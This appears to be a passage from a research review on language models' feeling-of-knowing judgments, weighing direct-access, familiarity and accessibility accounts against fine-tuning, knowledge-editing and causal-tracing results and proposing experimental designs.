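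The name check does not rely on the model's self-reports. It works best if each first name belongs to only one person in the experiment. If groups with the same number of mentions differ on this check, the filler has not balanced familiarity.

For multiple choice, the wrong options should be answers the model has learned for other people. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used three randomly selected incorrect celebrity names as the wrong options when testing reversed questions. With such options, the model can't succeed by choosing the only person, or the only city it has just read about. Multiple choice and production need separate scores, as the reversed questions show.

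To test new phrasings, Zucchet and colleagues randomly split the sentence templates between training and testing for each person. A template used to train the model on one person could therefore be used to test it on another. The model had seen every kind of sentence in training, but never the test sentence with that person's name, so it could not succeed just by reciting a memorized text.

The last check can follow the design of TOFU, which includes 100 questions about real authors and 117 about world facts, none of them part of the fine-tuning (*Distribution Preference Optimization*, 2025). The questions about real authors test whether training has affected closely related knowledge, and those about world facts test whether the damage extends further.

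### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can memorize a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people, then taught them to answer questions about half of them and tested them on the other half.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
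| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varied order | 96.6% |

A model trained many times on a single biography of each person predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text. But probes of its activations found little trace of a person's employer until just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have linked the employer to the whole sequence of earlier details instead of to the person. After training on varied biographies of each person, probes could identify nearly all six attributes before any of them had appeared in the text.

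FictionalQA found a similar result in models already trained on ordinary text. Training on the structured fact sheets led to almost immediate memorization but improved performance on the questions the least. Repeating one sentence 40 times is therefore a poor way to teach a fact, and a model that then rates its knowledge of the fact as low might be correct.

An experimenter could produce the same failure deliberately by describing each person in one group with a single fixed text and each person in another with varied texts, keeping the number of name and fact exposures equal. The model would store information about both groups but could answer questions only about the group with varied texts. Few other manipulations separate storage from answer accessibility this directly. The two groups might need to be trained into separate copies of the model, though, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that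 varied biographies of some people also made it easier for the model to answer questions about others.

### New facts that spread to other answers

Training on one fact can change answers to unrelated questions. Sun and colleagues trained models on 1,320 texts, most of them odd, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text about hurricanes ended by linking joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

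They measured the spread as

spillover = average of P after training / P before training

where P is the probability of the keyword after a prompt on the same theme that has nothing to do with the text. If the probability of "vermilion" as the color of sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, the ratio for that prompt is 200. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

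The probability the model gave the keyword in its original sentence before training predicted how far the keyword would spread. Spillover was common when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and slight when it was higher. This pattern was already clear after three presentations, even with 19 other training steps between them.

Fine-tuning can lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it was never taught. A model trained on statements that many invented people live in Oslo may start to answer "Oslo" for people whose city it never learned. The accessibility account predicts that the model will then rate its knowledge of those people's cities more highly. An experimenter who assumes that the model has no answer for these people could mistake this rise for an effect of familiarity. Experimenters should therefore sample answers to untaught questions before and after training to see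 whether one city has become more common.

Unsurprising answers reduce the risk of spillover, which is a reason to use well-known cities instead of invented ones. Sun and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce spillover. Rewriting a text so that it leads up to the surprising word in smaller steps reduced spillover by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced spillover by 96% in PaLM 2. Both methods largely preserved memory of the text itself.

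Training a model on new facts can also damage its recall of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on new people, its knowledge of the people it had learned earlier collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in texts about the earlier people helped only partly. Training for longer doesn't necessarily help. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a Llama model with 1 billion weights kept getting better at predicting the training texts, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Experimenters should therefore use recall tests, rather than the training score, to decide when to stop.

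### Training that changes willingness to say yes

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model claims to know the answer overall. Park and colleagues trained models with a reward for both correct answers and accurate knowledge judgments. For one Llama model with 3 billion weights, the share of "yes" judgments rose from 14.6% to 58.1%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 53.7% to 55.6%. For the smallest Qwen model, "yes" judgments fell from 53.8% to 37.9%, while the share of correct answers changed by one point. The judgments also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the training changed more than the rate of "yes" judgments.

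Park's training targeted the judgments themselves, but training on facts alone might have a similar side effect, because texts full of confident statements about unfamiliar people contain no examples of admitting ignorance. Zucchet and colleagues found that models began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen at the same time as they learned facts about individuals. They measured confidence in particular answers rather than knowledge judgments, but their result is a reason to expect those judgments to rise for untaught people too.

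A control copy can reveal such a shift. It would train on the same number of texts about the same people, but all of them would be filler, so it would learn the names but none of the cities. If its judgments about real trivia rise as much as those of the other copies, the new facts are not the cause. The D score already removes a shift that affects all eight copies equally, except when J is close to its limits. J can't exceed 1, so the same increase in the odds of "yes" raises a high J less. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a J of 0.50 to 0.60, but a J of 0.95 only to about 0.97. The two changes are the same size if we compare the logarithm of P(yes) / P(no) instead of J.

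## Do a model's judgments follow facts it has just been taught?

If a knowledge judgment is based on what a model has stored, then teaching the model a fact should change its judgment about that fact without further training. Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts to rule out cue familiarity. Fu and colleagues taught models the answers to real trivia questions and measured the effect on their judgments.

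### Invented facts and trained judgments

Park and colleagues first needed a way to improve a model's judgments. Ordinary fine-tuning works out from one reply at a time how each weight should change, but their reward depends on two replies from separate conversations, the answer and the judgment. They therefore used an evolution strategy, a method that needs only a final score. In each round they made 32 copies of the model, added small random changes to every copy's weights, and tested each copy on 256 trivia questions. For each question, a copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate judgment. The next version of the model combined the random changes, giving more influence to those that had scored well:

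new weights = old weights + (α / N) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

where N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random noise added to copy i, Fᵢ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step.

After 750 rounds of training on TriviaQA, the type-2 d′ of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights had risen from 0.20 to 0.93. But models answer familiar trivia questions correctly more often than unfamiliar ones, so the model might only have learned to judge by familiarity.

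To test this, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the original model for ten passes on half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' dataset of invented events. They then applied the judgment training, again using only real trivia, so the model never practised judging its knowledge of the invented events.

| Stage | Answered correctly | Type-2 d′ | Judgments that matched the answers |
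|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% |
| After learning half of the pairs | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% |
| After judgment training on trivia | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% |

Accuracy rose by 50 points in the second stage, but the judgments remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judgments automatically reflect what the model has stored. If they did, they should have begun to separate the facts the model had learned from those it had not.

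Judgment training then raised d′ to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that the training links a model's judgments to its new knowledge, independently of cue familiarity. They reason that the model can't have been familiar with the events from its original training, because the events are fictional. They also tried two common reinforcement learning methods, but these erased nearly all the new facts before the judgments improved.

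### Were the taught questions simply more familiar?

The fine-tuning could have made the invented events familiar. Whether this matters depends on which questions Park and colleagues used in the final test. Their appendix gives the fine-tuning settings but not the test questions.

The accuracy figures suggest that the test covered every pair. If it did, and the model got all of the taught half right and 1.45% of the rest, its accuracy would be (100 + 1.45) / 2, or 50.7%, which is close to the reported figures. If the test covered only the taught half, ten passes would have taught the model only about half of the answers, which seems unlikely. If it covered only the other half, the model would have had to work out about half of those answers from its training on different questions, which seems even less likely.

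The test therefore probably covered both halves. If so, nearly all the right answers were to questions from the fine-tuning, and nearly all the wrong ones were to questions the model had never processed. A rule based only on whether a question is familiar could then produce the same result. For example, saying "yes" to 60% of the taught questions and 35% of the others would give a d′ of about 0.64. Judgment training on trivia could have strengthened such a rule.

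FictionalQA has about 30 questions per event after filtering, which weakens this objection. If Park and colleagues split the pairs at random, the model probably learned answers about nearly every event, and the names in the untaught questions became familiar too. The two halves would then differ mainly in whether the model had seen the exact question. Even that difference might be small, because fine-tuning often trains a model to predict only the answers, not the questions. An experimenter could check by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the text of taught and untaught questions.

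The last column of the table raises another problem. After judgment training, the model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, and its judgments matched whether its answers were correct 48.97% of the time. Saying "no" to every question would have matched 48.91% of the time. If all three figures in that row describe the same questions, they are compatible only if the model said "yes" to about one question in a thousand. The same calculation for the previous row gives a "yes" rate of roughly half or more.

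A d′ based on so few "yes" judgments is very unstable, so an AUROC computed from J would be more informative. The model would also have judged almost all of the facts it had just learned to be unknown to it.

To separate familiarity from answer accessibility, the experiment needs a group of questions that the model sees as often as the taught ones, but without answers.

| Group | Fine-tuning texts | Question familiar | Answer accessible |
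|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | The question and its answer, ten times | Yes | Yes |
| Familiar only | The question without an answer, ten times | Yes | No |
| New | None | No | No |

The questions without answers could appear in texts such as lists for a future quiz. Pairing them with "I don't know" would teach the model to refuse, which would spoil the comparison. The model should learn to predict the wording of taught and familiar-only questions equally well. If J is higher for taught questions than for familiar-only ones, the model is using something besides familiarity with the question. If J is equally high in both groups and lower for new questions, familiarity is enough to explain the result. Rotating the questions among the groups in different copies of the model would remove the effects of wording.

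### Judgments after training on real trivia

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on trivia answers and tested them on other trivia questions. They then trained the fine-tuned models to judge whether they could answer.

| Model | Accuracy before → after answer training | AUROC before | AUROC after answer training | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
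| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Answer training raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six, but five of the six drops were small. The 3-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell by 0.220, and no other model's fell by more than 0.042. The two smallest models' AUROCs were already close to chance before the training. On a test of 1,000 questions, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a standard error of just under 0.02, so some of the smaller drops may be noise.

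The table also doesn't directly test whether judgments follow new facts, because the test questions were not the ones used in training. The models may have become better at recalling facts they already had, or at giving answers in the expected form. Even so, their "yes" rates did not rise in line with their accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, but its "yes" rate fell from about 66% to 51% (calculated from the error rates that Fu and colleagues report).

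A separate experiment with the same model covered both kinds of question. Fu and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a gentler method, in which they sampled the model's own replies, replaced only the wrong answers, and trained the model on just the words of the answer.

| Stage | Taught questions: accuracy / AUROC | Other questions: accuracy / AUROC |
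|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0% / 0.702 | 67.2% / 0.688 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.4% / 0.458 | 54.6% / 0.519 |
| Gentler fine-tuning | 96.6% / 0.575 | 67.9% / 0.603 |
| Gentler fine-tuning, then judgment training | 96.7% / 0.803 | 69.9% / 0.770 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, AUROC on the taught questions was below chance. Outdated judgments alone would not have produced such a low score. Suppose the training had left every J unchanged. Out of every 1,000 taught questions, the model originally answered 680 correctly, and training added 194. If the model forgot none of the 680, and the 194 had the same range of J as the questions it still got wrong, the new AUROC would be

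(680 / 874) × 0.702 + (194 / 874) × 0.5 ≈ 0.66

The actual AUROC was 0.458, so the training must also have disrupted the judgments. The same calculation for the gentler method gives 0.64, but the actual AUROC was 0.575.

Fu and colleagues report that, after ordinary fine-tuning, the model judged almost every question answerable. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a possible cause. Training a model to give answers that contain facts it doesn't know may teach it to answer questions whether or not it knows the answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same Qwen model became less likely to say "yes" in the seven-model comparison.

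The size of the disruption also depends on the training settings. When Fu and colleagues repeated the ordinary fine-tuning three times with larger batches, AUROC on the other questions ranged from 0.619 to 0.635, well above the 0.519 in the table.

### Edits and repeated updates

Fine-tuning changes many things about a model besides its knowledge of the chosen facts. Knowledge editing is meant to be more selective. One method, MEMIT, calculates changes to certain weights so that a model gives new answers to a chosen batch of questions. Fu and colleagues used it to edit 200 facts.

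| Questions | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 edited facts | 3.5% → 64.0% | 0.594 → 0.553 |
| 1,000 other trivia questions | 63.3% → 62.7% | 0.726 → 0.709 |

The drop for the edited facts is weak evidence that editing made the judgments worse, because the model had answered only 7 of the 200 questions correctly beforehand, which gives the first AUROC a standard error of about 0.12. The AUROC after editing is more useful because it compares 128 right answers with 72 wrong ones. At 0.553 it is not clearly above chance, so the judgments barely separated the facts the model could now answer from those it could not. Judgments on other questions were nearly as good as before, so the edit had not caused general damage. A readout of stored facts could still explain this result if some of the 72 failed edits stored an answer that the model could not produce.

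Fu and colleagues also studied repeated updates by teaching the model the 5,000 trivia questions in three successive sets, using the gentler method. After the first round, they trained a separate set of weights to judge whether the model could answer a question. They kept one copy of these weights frozen and retrained another after each later round. They tested both copies on the same 1,000 questions, none of which the model had seen in training.

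| Round | Frozen judge: AUROC | Frozen judge: "yes" before wrong answers | Retrained judge: AUROC | Retrained judge: "yes" before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 0.798 | 45.5% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 68.8% | 0.800 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 0.754 | 75.2% | 0.797 | 19.5% |

The frozen judge's AUROC fell by only 0.044 over the two later rounds, but it output "yes" before three-quarters of the wrong answers instead of fewer than half. Its scores had shifted toward "yes" but still ranked questions fairly well. Looking only at the written judgments would therefore lead an experimenter to overestimate how much information about correctness the judge had lost.

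Repeated editing can also make models' confidence less reliable when they weigh evidence. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) measured how well confidence ranked the models' answers on such tasks, using the average error rate as a model answers more and more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Editing raised this average by 0.07 to 0.13 across two model families, two datasets and several ways of choosing and wording the questions, compared with at most 0.005 in a matched control. The models' general accuracy did not suffer. Weighing evidence is a different task from judging whether one knows an answer, but the result also suggests that training can damage confidence without damaging answers.

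The opposite test would be to remove a fact. If the answer became inaccessible while the question stayed as familiar as before, a judgment based on answer accessibility should fall, but one based on familiarity should not. The removal method must not simply train the model to refuse the question, because J could then fall even if the answer were still stored.

### Is the link to "yes" broken?

A defender of direct access can reply that the model still detects what it has stored, but that fine-tuning has disturbed the link between detecting a fact and answering "yes". The judgments would then be wrong even though the detection worked.

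In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can stop admitting ignorance after fine-tuning and still retain the information needed to recognize unanswerable questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions from HotpotQA, which made it much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. It recovered substantially after only 60 steps of training on when to admit ignorance. Probes trained on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions also worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so the relevant information had survived in much the same form.

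They then restored selected weights to their pre-fine-tuning values and adjusted them to fit the rest of the model. In a test with questions about nonexistent concepts, the fine-tuned model had refused unanswerable questions 14 points more often than answerable ones. The repair increased this gap to 36 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA went from 30.7% to 30.3%. So a model that has lost much of its ability to express ignorance can regain it with little effect on what it learned.

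This is good evidence that a model can have an internal signal and fail to express it, but the signal may not reflect stored facts. The probes were trained and tested on FalseQA, a set of questions that includes false premises, which a probe may be able to detect from the question alone. Similarly, a model can recognize a nonexistent concept by its unfamiliar name. Neither test measures whether the internal signal changes when the model learns a particular fact.

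Some of Fu's results also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning damaged more than the model's use of the word "yes". Before fine-tuning, the probability that the model gave to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.723 on the taught questions and 0.730 on the others. Afterwards, these scores fell to 0.590 and 0.541. This measure doesn't require the model to make a judgment, so a broken link to "yes" can't explain the decline. The answer probabilities had lost much of their information about correctness, though a readout elsewhere in the model could have survived.

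The disturbed-link reply is compatible with the success of judgment training. In the seven-model comparison, this training raised every AUROC above its original level and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. Park and colleagues found that a small part of the weight changes could produce much of the improvement. When they applied only the largest 10% of the changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, d′ on trivia rose from 0.20 to 0.75. Applying all the changes raised it to 0.93.

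Still, judgment training may teach a model a new rule instead of restoring the link between its judgments and its knowledge. When Yax and colleagues trained models' confidence, for example, it often followed how strongly a model preferred one answer, whether or not that answer was right. Judgment training also sometimes fails. Two Llama 2 models remained at chance level (an AUROC of 0.500) after it, although they answered 64% and 70% of the questions correctly.

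Fu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a trained judgment can follow new facts. They saved versions of the model at several points while it was learning and trained a single judge on all of them, so the correct judgment for the same question could change from "no" to "yes" as the model learned the answer. In a small separate study, a judge trained this way and then frozen had an AUROC above 0.80 on every saved version, for both taught and other questions. But AUROC compares different questions at the same point in training. If models learn easy questions first and hard ones last, a judge that ranks questions by difficulty could score well throughout. A more informative test would compare J for the same question just before and just after the model learns the answer.

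To find where in the model the judgment arises, Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject of a question, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see when the yes-or-no judgment recovered. In the 7-billion-parameter model, recovery was strongest at layers 20 and 21 of 28, under six wordings of the judgment prompt. Earlier work with a similar method had located factual associations about a third of the way through a model. Training on answers mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgments mostly changed the late ones. New facts could therefore change the information reaching the late layers without changing how those layers turn it into a judgment. This is equally consistent with a disturbed link and a cue-based judgment, because the late layers could be using familiarity or accessible content. Fu and colleagues also caution that the locations depend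 on the prompt and the method.

A stronger test of the disturbed-link reply would be to train a probe on the original model, freeze the probe, and apply it to copies of the model after teaching new facts to only some of them. If the probe's score rose in the copies that learned a fact, but not in copies that saw the same question equally often without its answer, the model would have an internal signal that follows its new knowledge. If J did not also rise, the failure would likely be in the link between that signal and "yes". Even this result would not establish direct access, because the signal could still come from the answer becoming easier to produce.

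## Which patterns of results would favor which account?

If J rose in the copies of a model that had learned a fact, direct access and accessibility would both explain the rise. Most single results are likewise consistent with at least two accounts, so an experimenter needs several manipulations for which the accounts predict different results.

Another possibility is the learned difficulty account, on which a model judges whether it knows an answer from the kind of question it is asked. For example, it may have learned that models usually fail on the birthplaces of minor athletes, and say "no" to all such questions without using anything it has stored about the athlete. This account is a serious rival because predictors that use only the question, or only other models' failures, perform well.

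### Six manipulations

The table gives the change in J that each account predicts in its pure form. Unless a row names another comparison, the control matches the manipulation in length or number of training texts.

| Manipulation | Direct access | Cue familiarity | Accessibility | Two-stage model | Learned difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question's terms | None | Rise | None | Rise | None |
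| Supply wrong related content (compared with equally familiar text that offers no answer) | None | None | Rise | Rise if the subject is familiar | None |
| Hint at the answer (correct first letter compared with a wrong one) | None | None | Rise if it brings more to mind | Same, if the subject is familiar | None |
| Teach names without facts | None | Rise | None | Rise | None |
| Teach facts with name exposure held equal | Rise | None | Rise | Rise, mostly for familiar names | None |
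| Overwrite a right answer with a wrong one | Fall | None | None | None | None |

Repeating terms and teaching names both test familiarity and are worth doing together. A rise in J after repetition alone could mean that the model treats the extra text in the prompt as help with the question. This can't explain a rise after fine-tuning on names, when the prompt contains no extra text.

Supplying wrong content can distinguish the direct-access account from the accessibility account in a way that teaching facts can't. The letter hint is less decisive because, in Hart's graded version of direct access, the letter becomes part of the cue and may strengthen the cue's link to the target.

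*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing weights in one layer, for example so that a model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of the edits succeeded. If the edited model produces "Paris" as readily as it used to produce "Seattle", familiarity and accessibility are unchanged. A monitor that detects the correct answer should then lower J, while one that detects any stored answer should leave J unchanged. The edit may have overridden "Seattle" without erasing it, so the experiment should include a multiple-choice test for any remaining trace.

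Fu and colleagues' edit had the opposite effect, turning mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. They reported the AUROC before and after the edit, but this comparison requires the average J.

The learned difficulty account predicts no change in J in any row. That result would also fit a model that answers "yes" to everything, so the account needs a positive test. If the account is right, J should vary with how often other models fail a question, even when the tested model can answer it correctly.

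### The table as a regression

A regression estimates how much each factor adds to the judgment when the others stay the same:

J = b₀ + b₁F + b₂A + b₃C + b₄(F × A) + error

For the invented people described earlier, F could be 1 for a name that appears in 500 texts and 0 for one that appears in 50. A is 1 if most of the model's 20 sampled answers agree, whether they are right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the answer they agree on is correct, and 0 otherwise. F × A is 1 only when the name is familiar and an answer is accessible, so b₂ is the effect of accessibility for unfamiliar names and b₂ + b₄ is its effect for familiar ones.

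| Account | Must be above zero | Should be near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | b₃ | b₁, b₂, b₄ |
| Cue familiarity | b₁ | b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| Accessibility | b₂ | b₁, b₃, b₄ |
| Two-stage model | b₁ and b₄ | b₂, b₃ |
| Learned difficulty | The coefficient of an added predictor, D | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |

D is the share of other models that fail the question. Omitting it would mix some of its effect into the estimates for F and A, because hard questions tend to concern obscure subjects and draw scattered answers. Rotating the facts among copies of one model also solves this problem, because D is then the same for every copy.

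Leaving out C, the average judgments that Koriat and Levy-Sadot found for their sets of four questions correspond to 32 + 11F + 2A + 10(F × A), in percentage points. Most of the effect of accessibility is in the interaction term, F × A, as the two-stage model requires.

An interaction like this can depend on the scale. The same change in the odds of "yes" moves a J near 0.5 more than a J near 0, so accessibility could seem to matter more for familiar names even if the two factors act independently. The experimenter should therefore repeat the analysis with the logarithm of P(yes) / P(no). On any scale, the strict two-stage model predicts that accessibility has no effect when the name is unfamiliar. Finding no effect would mean little unless J started well above zero.

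A positive b₃ is necessary for direct access but does not establish it, because correct answers tend to come to mind more easily than wrong ones, and C may pick up ease that A fails to measure. How large the coefficient should be is also unclear from research on people. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note conflicting findings in earlier studies on whether the accuracy of retrieved fragments affects the feeling of knowing. Sampling answers from a model allows a stricter test, because the experimenter can compare right and wrong answers that the model gives equally often and with equal probability.

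The regression can be badly wrong with ordinary questions. Suppose J depends entirely on familiarity, familiarity and accessibility correlate at 0.8, and page views capture only half of the real variation in familiarity. With all variables standardized, the regression would give accessibility a coefficient of 0.59 and page views 0.37. Accessibility would look like the stronger influence although it had none, because it carries information about familiarity that page views miss. In an experiment that makes familiarity and accessibility independent, the coefficient for accessibility would be zero.

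Choosing questions to match can also mislead, as Koriat and Levy-Sadot note about their own sets. Suppose an experimenter picks people whose city the model named in exactly 10 of 20 samples, some with 500 mentions and some with 50. If the model generally does better on people with more mentions, its score of only 10 on the 500-mention people was partly bad luck. On the next 20 samples, it will do better on them and worse on the people with 50 mentions. The experimenter should therefore select questions using one set of samples and confirm the match on another.

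### An example with made-up numbers

In this example with invented numbers, an experimenter asks a model 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure people. J averages 0.74 for the famous people and 0.44 for the obscure ones. The experimenter then samples answers and sorts the questions by which answers the model produces.

| What comes to mind | Famous people | Obscure people | J predicted by accessibility | J predicted by direct access |
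|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70 questions | 20 questions | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| A wrong answer | 20 questions | 20 questions | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| No consistent answer | 10 questions | 60 questions | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The accessibility account predicts an average of 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74 for the famous people and 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.44 for the obscure ones. The direct-access account predicts 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.74 for the famous people and 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.44 for the obscure ones. Both accounts fit the averages exactly, but a rule that gave 0.74 to every famous name and 0.44 to every obscure one would too.

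Questions that bring up a wrong answer distinguish the accounts. If J averages 0.80 on these questions for both groups of people, and 0.20 on questions with no consistent answer, only the accessibility account fits. The regression would then give J = 0.20 + 0.60A, with b₃ = 0. The direct-access account would instead require J = 0.32 + 0.60C.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot's students produced something close to the first pattern. Their judgments averaged 77 after they gave an answer and 37 after they gave none, although only about a quarter of the answers were correct. Even if every correct answer had received the maximum of 100, the wrong ones would still have averaged about 70. This figure is approximate because the published averages weight students equally, not answers. A defender of direct access can still say that the students had detected stored answers that were wrong.

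### Inferences that do not follow

Finding no effect of priming would not be enough to favor direct access, because the accessibility and learned difficulty accounts in the table also predict no effect of repeated terms. The prime may also have been too weak, the model may have discounted it, or the terms may already have been as familiar as they could get. A small experiment could also miss a real effect. If the effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.30, a study of 100 questions that finds an average of exactly zero still can't exclude a rise of 0.05. With 1,600 questions, the 95% interval shrinks to about 0.015 on either side.

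Koriat's argument that accurate judgments don't require inspecting memory applies to models too. The accessibility rule in the made-up example never uses correctness, yet its AUROC is 0.82, with ties counting as half. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly attributes Gemma 3 27B's decisions to abstain on multiple-choice questions to internal confidence signals, not to privileged access to whether the answer is correct. Activations just before the answer predicted the model's stated confidence fairly well, but activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost none of it, so the question alone contributed little in that task. Familiarity could still matter more in knowledge judgments about open questions, which have no options to draw on.

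A trained judge can rely on information that the model didn't use before training. When Fu and colleagues trained only the judgments of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the AUROC of those judgments rose from 0.529 to 0.784, while the model's accuracy rose by just 2 points. The model had hardly used whatever the trained judgments relied on when it made its original judgments. Training on correctness also rewards the use of any sign that happens to predict correctness in the training questions. An experimenter could test this by training one judge on questions where the model usually knows the answer if the name is familiar, and another on questions where it usually doesn't. If b₁ differs between the two judges, it reflects their training data more than anything built into the model.

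Nelson and colleagues listed 12 possible mechanisms for the feeling of knowing, and several could operate at once, so evidence for one account is not evidence against the others. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016) found that people gave higher judgments when the background context was familiar, and higher ones still when it was the context in which they had studied the pair. A familiar context also changed how long people searched before giving up, but restoring the study context did not, which suggests that the two effects arise through different mechanisms.

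A model that judges half its questions by familiarity and the other half by accessibility could produce the same average coefficients as one that gives familiarity and accessibility half weight each on every question. Changing F and A separately for each question would distinguish the two models, because the first model's judgment of each question would respond to only one of the changes.

### Does the order of processing help?

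In people, the speed of a judgment helps somewhat to distinguish the accounts, because a judgment made before a search for the answer can't use the results of that search. Brain recordings help less. *Comparing electrophysiological correlates of judgment of learning and feeling of knowing* (2019) tested 60 people on faces and names and found signals related to the feeling of knowing from about 200 milliseconds. But as with the arithmetic recordings, an early signal doesn't show what the judgment is based on, and a late judgment can still use an early signal, such as the familiarity of the question.

 

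A language model has no comparable response time, because it passes every token through the same fixed sequence of layers. Researchers instead ask at which layer a judgment takes shape. Fu and colleagues did this with causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues developed to locate facts. It compares three runs of a model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
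2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" at the input, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer, then let the model continue.

The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

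In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.401, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.400. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where restoration helps most.

Across 1,000 statements, noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answers by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. This recovery is the evidence for placing factual recall about a third of the way through a model.

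Fu and colleagues measured the recovery of the yes-or-no judgment instead of the answer. Recovery peaked late in the 7-billion-parameter model, about two-thirds of the way through its layers, and a late peak also appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They take this as a sign that the model is making a judgment about its knowledge, which is distinct from recalling the fact.

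### Why a late peak decides little

A late peak is partly a consequence of the method. The last layers at the end of a prompt feed directly into the model's next word, so restoring them will bring back almost any output. When Meng and colleagues studied facts, they found an early site at the subject's name and also a late one at the last token of the prompt, which they called unsurprising.

A fair comparison would match token positions. Fu and colleagues' late signal lies in the text that follows the question, so it should be compared with the late site for facts. At the question's tokens, restoration affected the judgment mainly in the early and middle layers, much as it does for facts. A useful control would be to trace another yes-or-no response about the same question, such as whether it mentions a person. If the effect on that response also peaked two-thirds of the way through the layers,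 the depth would have little to do with judging knowledge.

Factual recall also continues past the first third of the layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked the last token of a prompt from drawing on earlier tokens at selected layers. They describe recall in three steps: early layers add many associated facts to the subject's representation, information about what the question asks then reaches the last token, and upper layers extract the answer. Blocking access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. A judgment that forms two-thirds of the way through the layers could therefore come before, during or after the model extracts the answer.

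By then, the model has information it could use under either cue-based account. GPT-2's representation of the subject "Iron Man" pointed to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some attention heads extract facts about the subject that don't answer the question, and that others bring up many possible answers of the right type. A late judgment could use this content, or only the name's familiarity.

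The noise can't separate these possibilities because a corrupted name is no longer familiar, no longer brings up related content and no longer leads to the answer. Restoring the right activation reverses all three effects at once.

Fu and colleagues also found the late signal whether or not the model's answer was correct, and whether the model judged "yes" or "no". They illustrate this with just ten questions for the 14-billion-parameter model, only one of which it answered correctly but judged unanswerable. Even with more questions, the finding would not count against direct access, because a mechanism that checks for a stored answer could work in the same layers whether or not it finds one. Distinguishing the accounts requires knowing whether the signal's value follows familiarity, accessible content or the correct answer, which can't be inferred from the signal's location.

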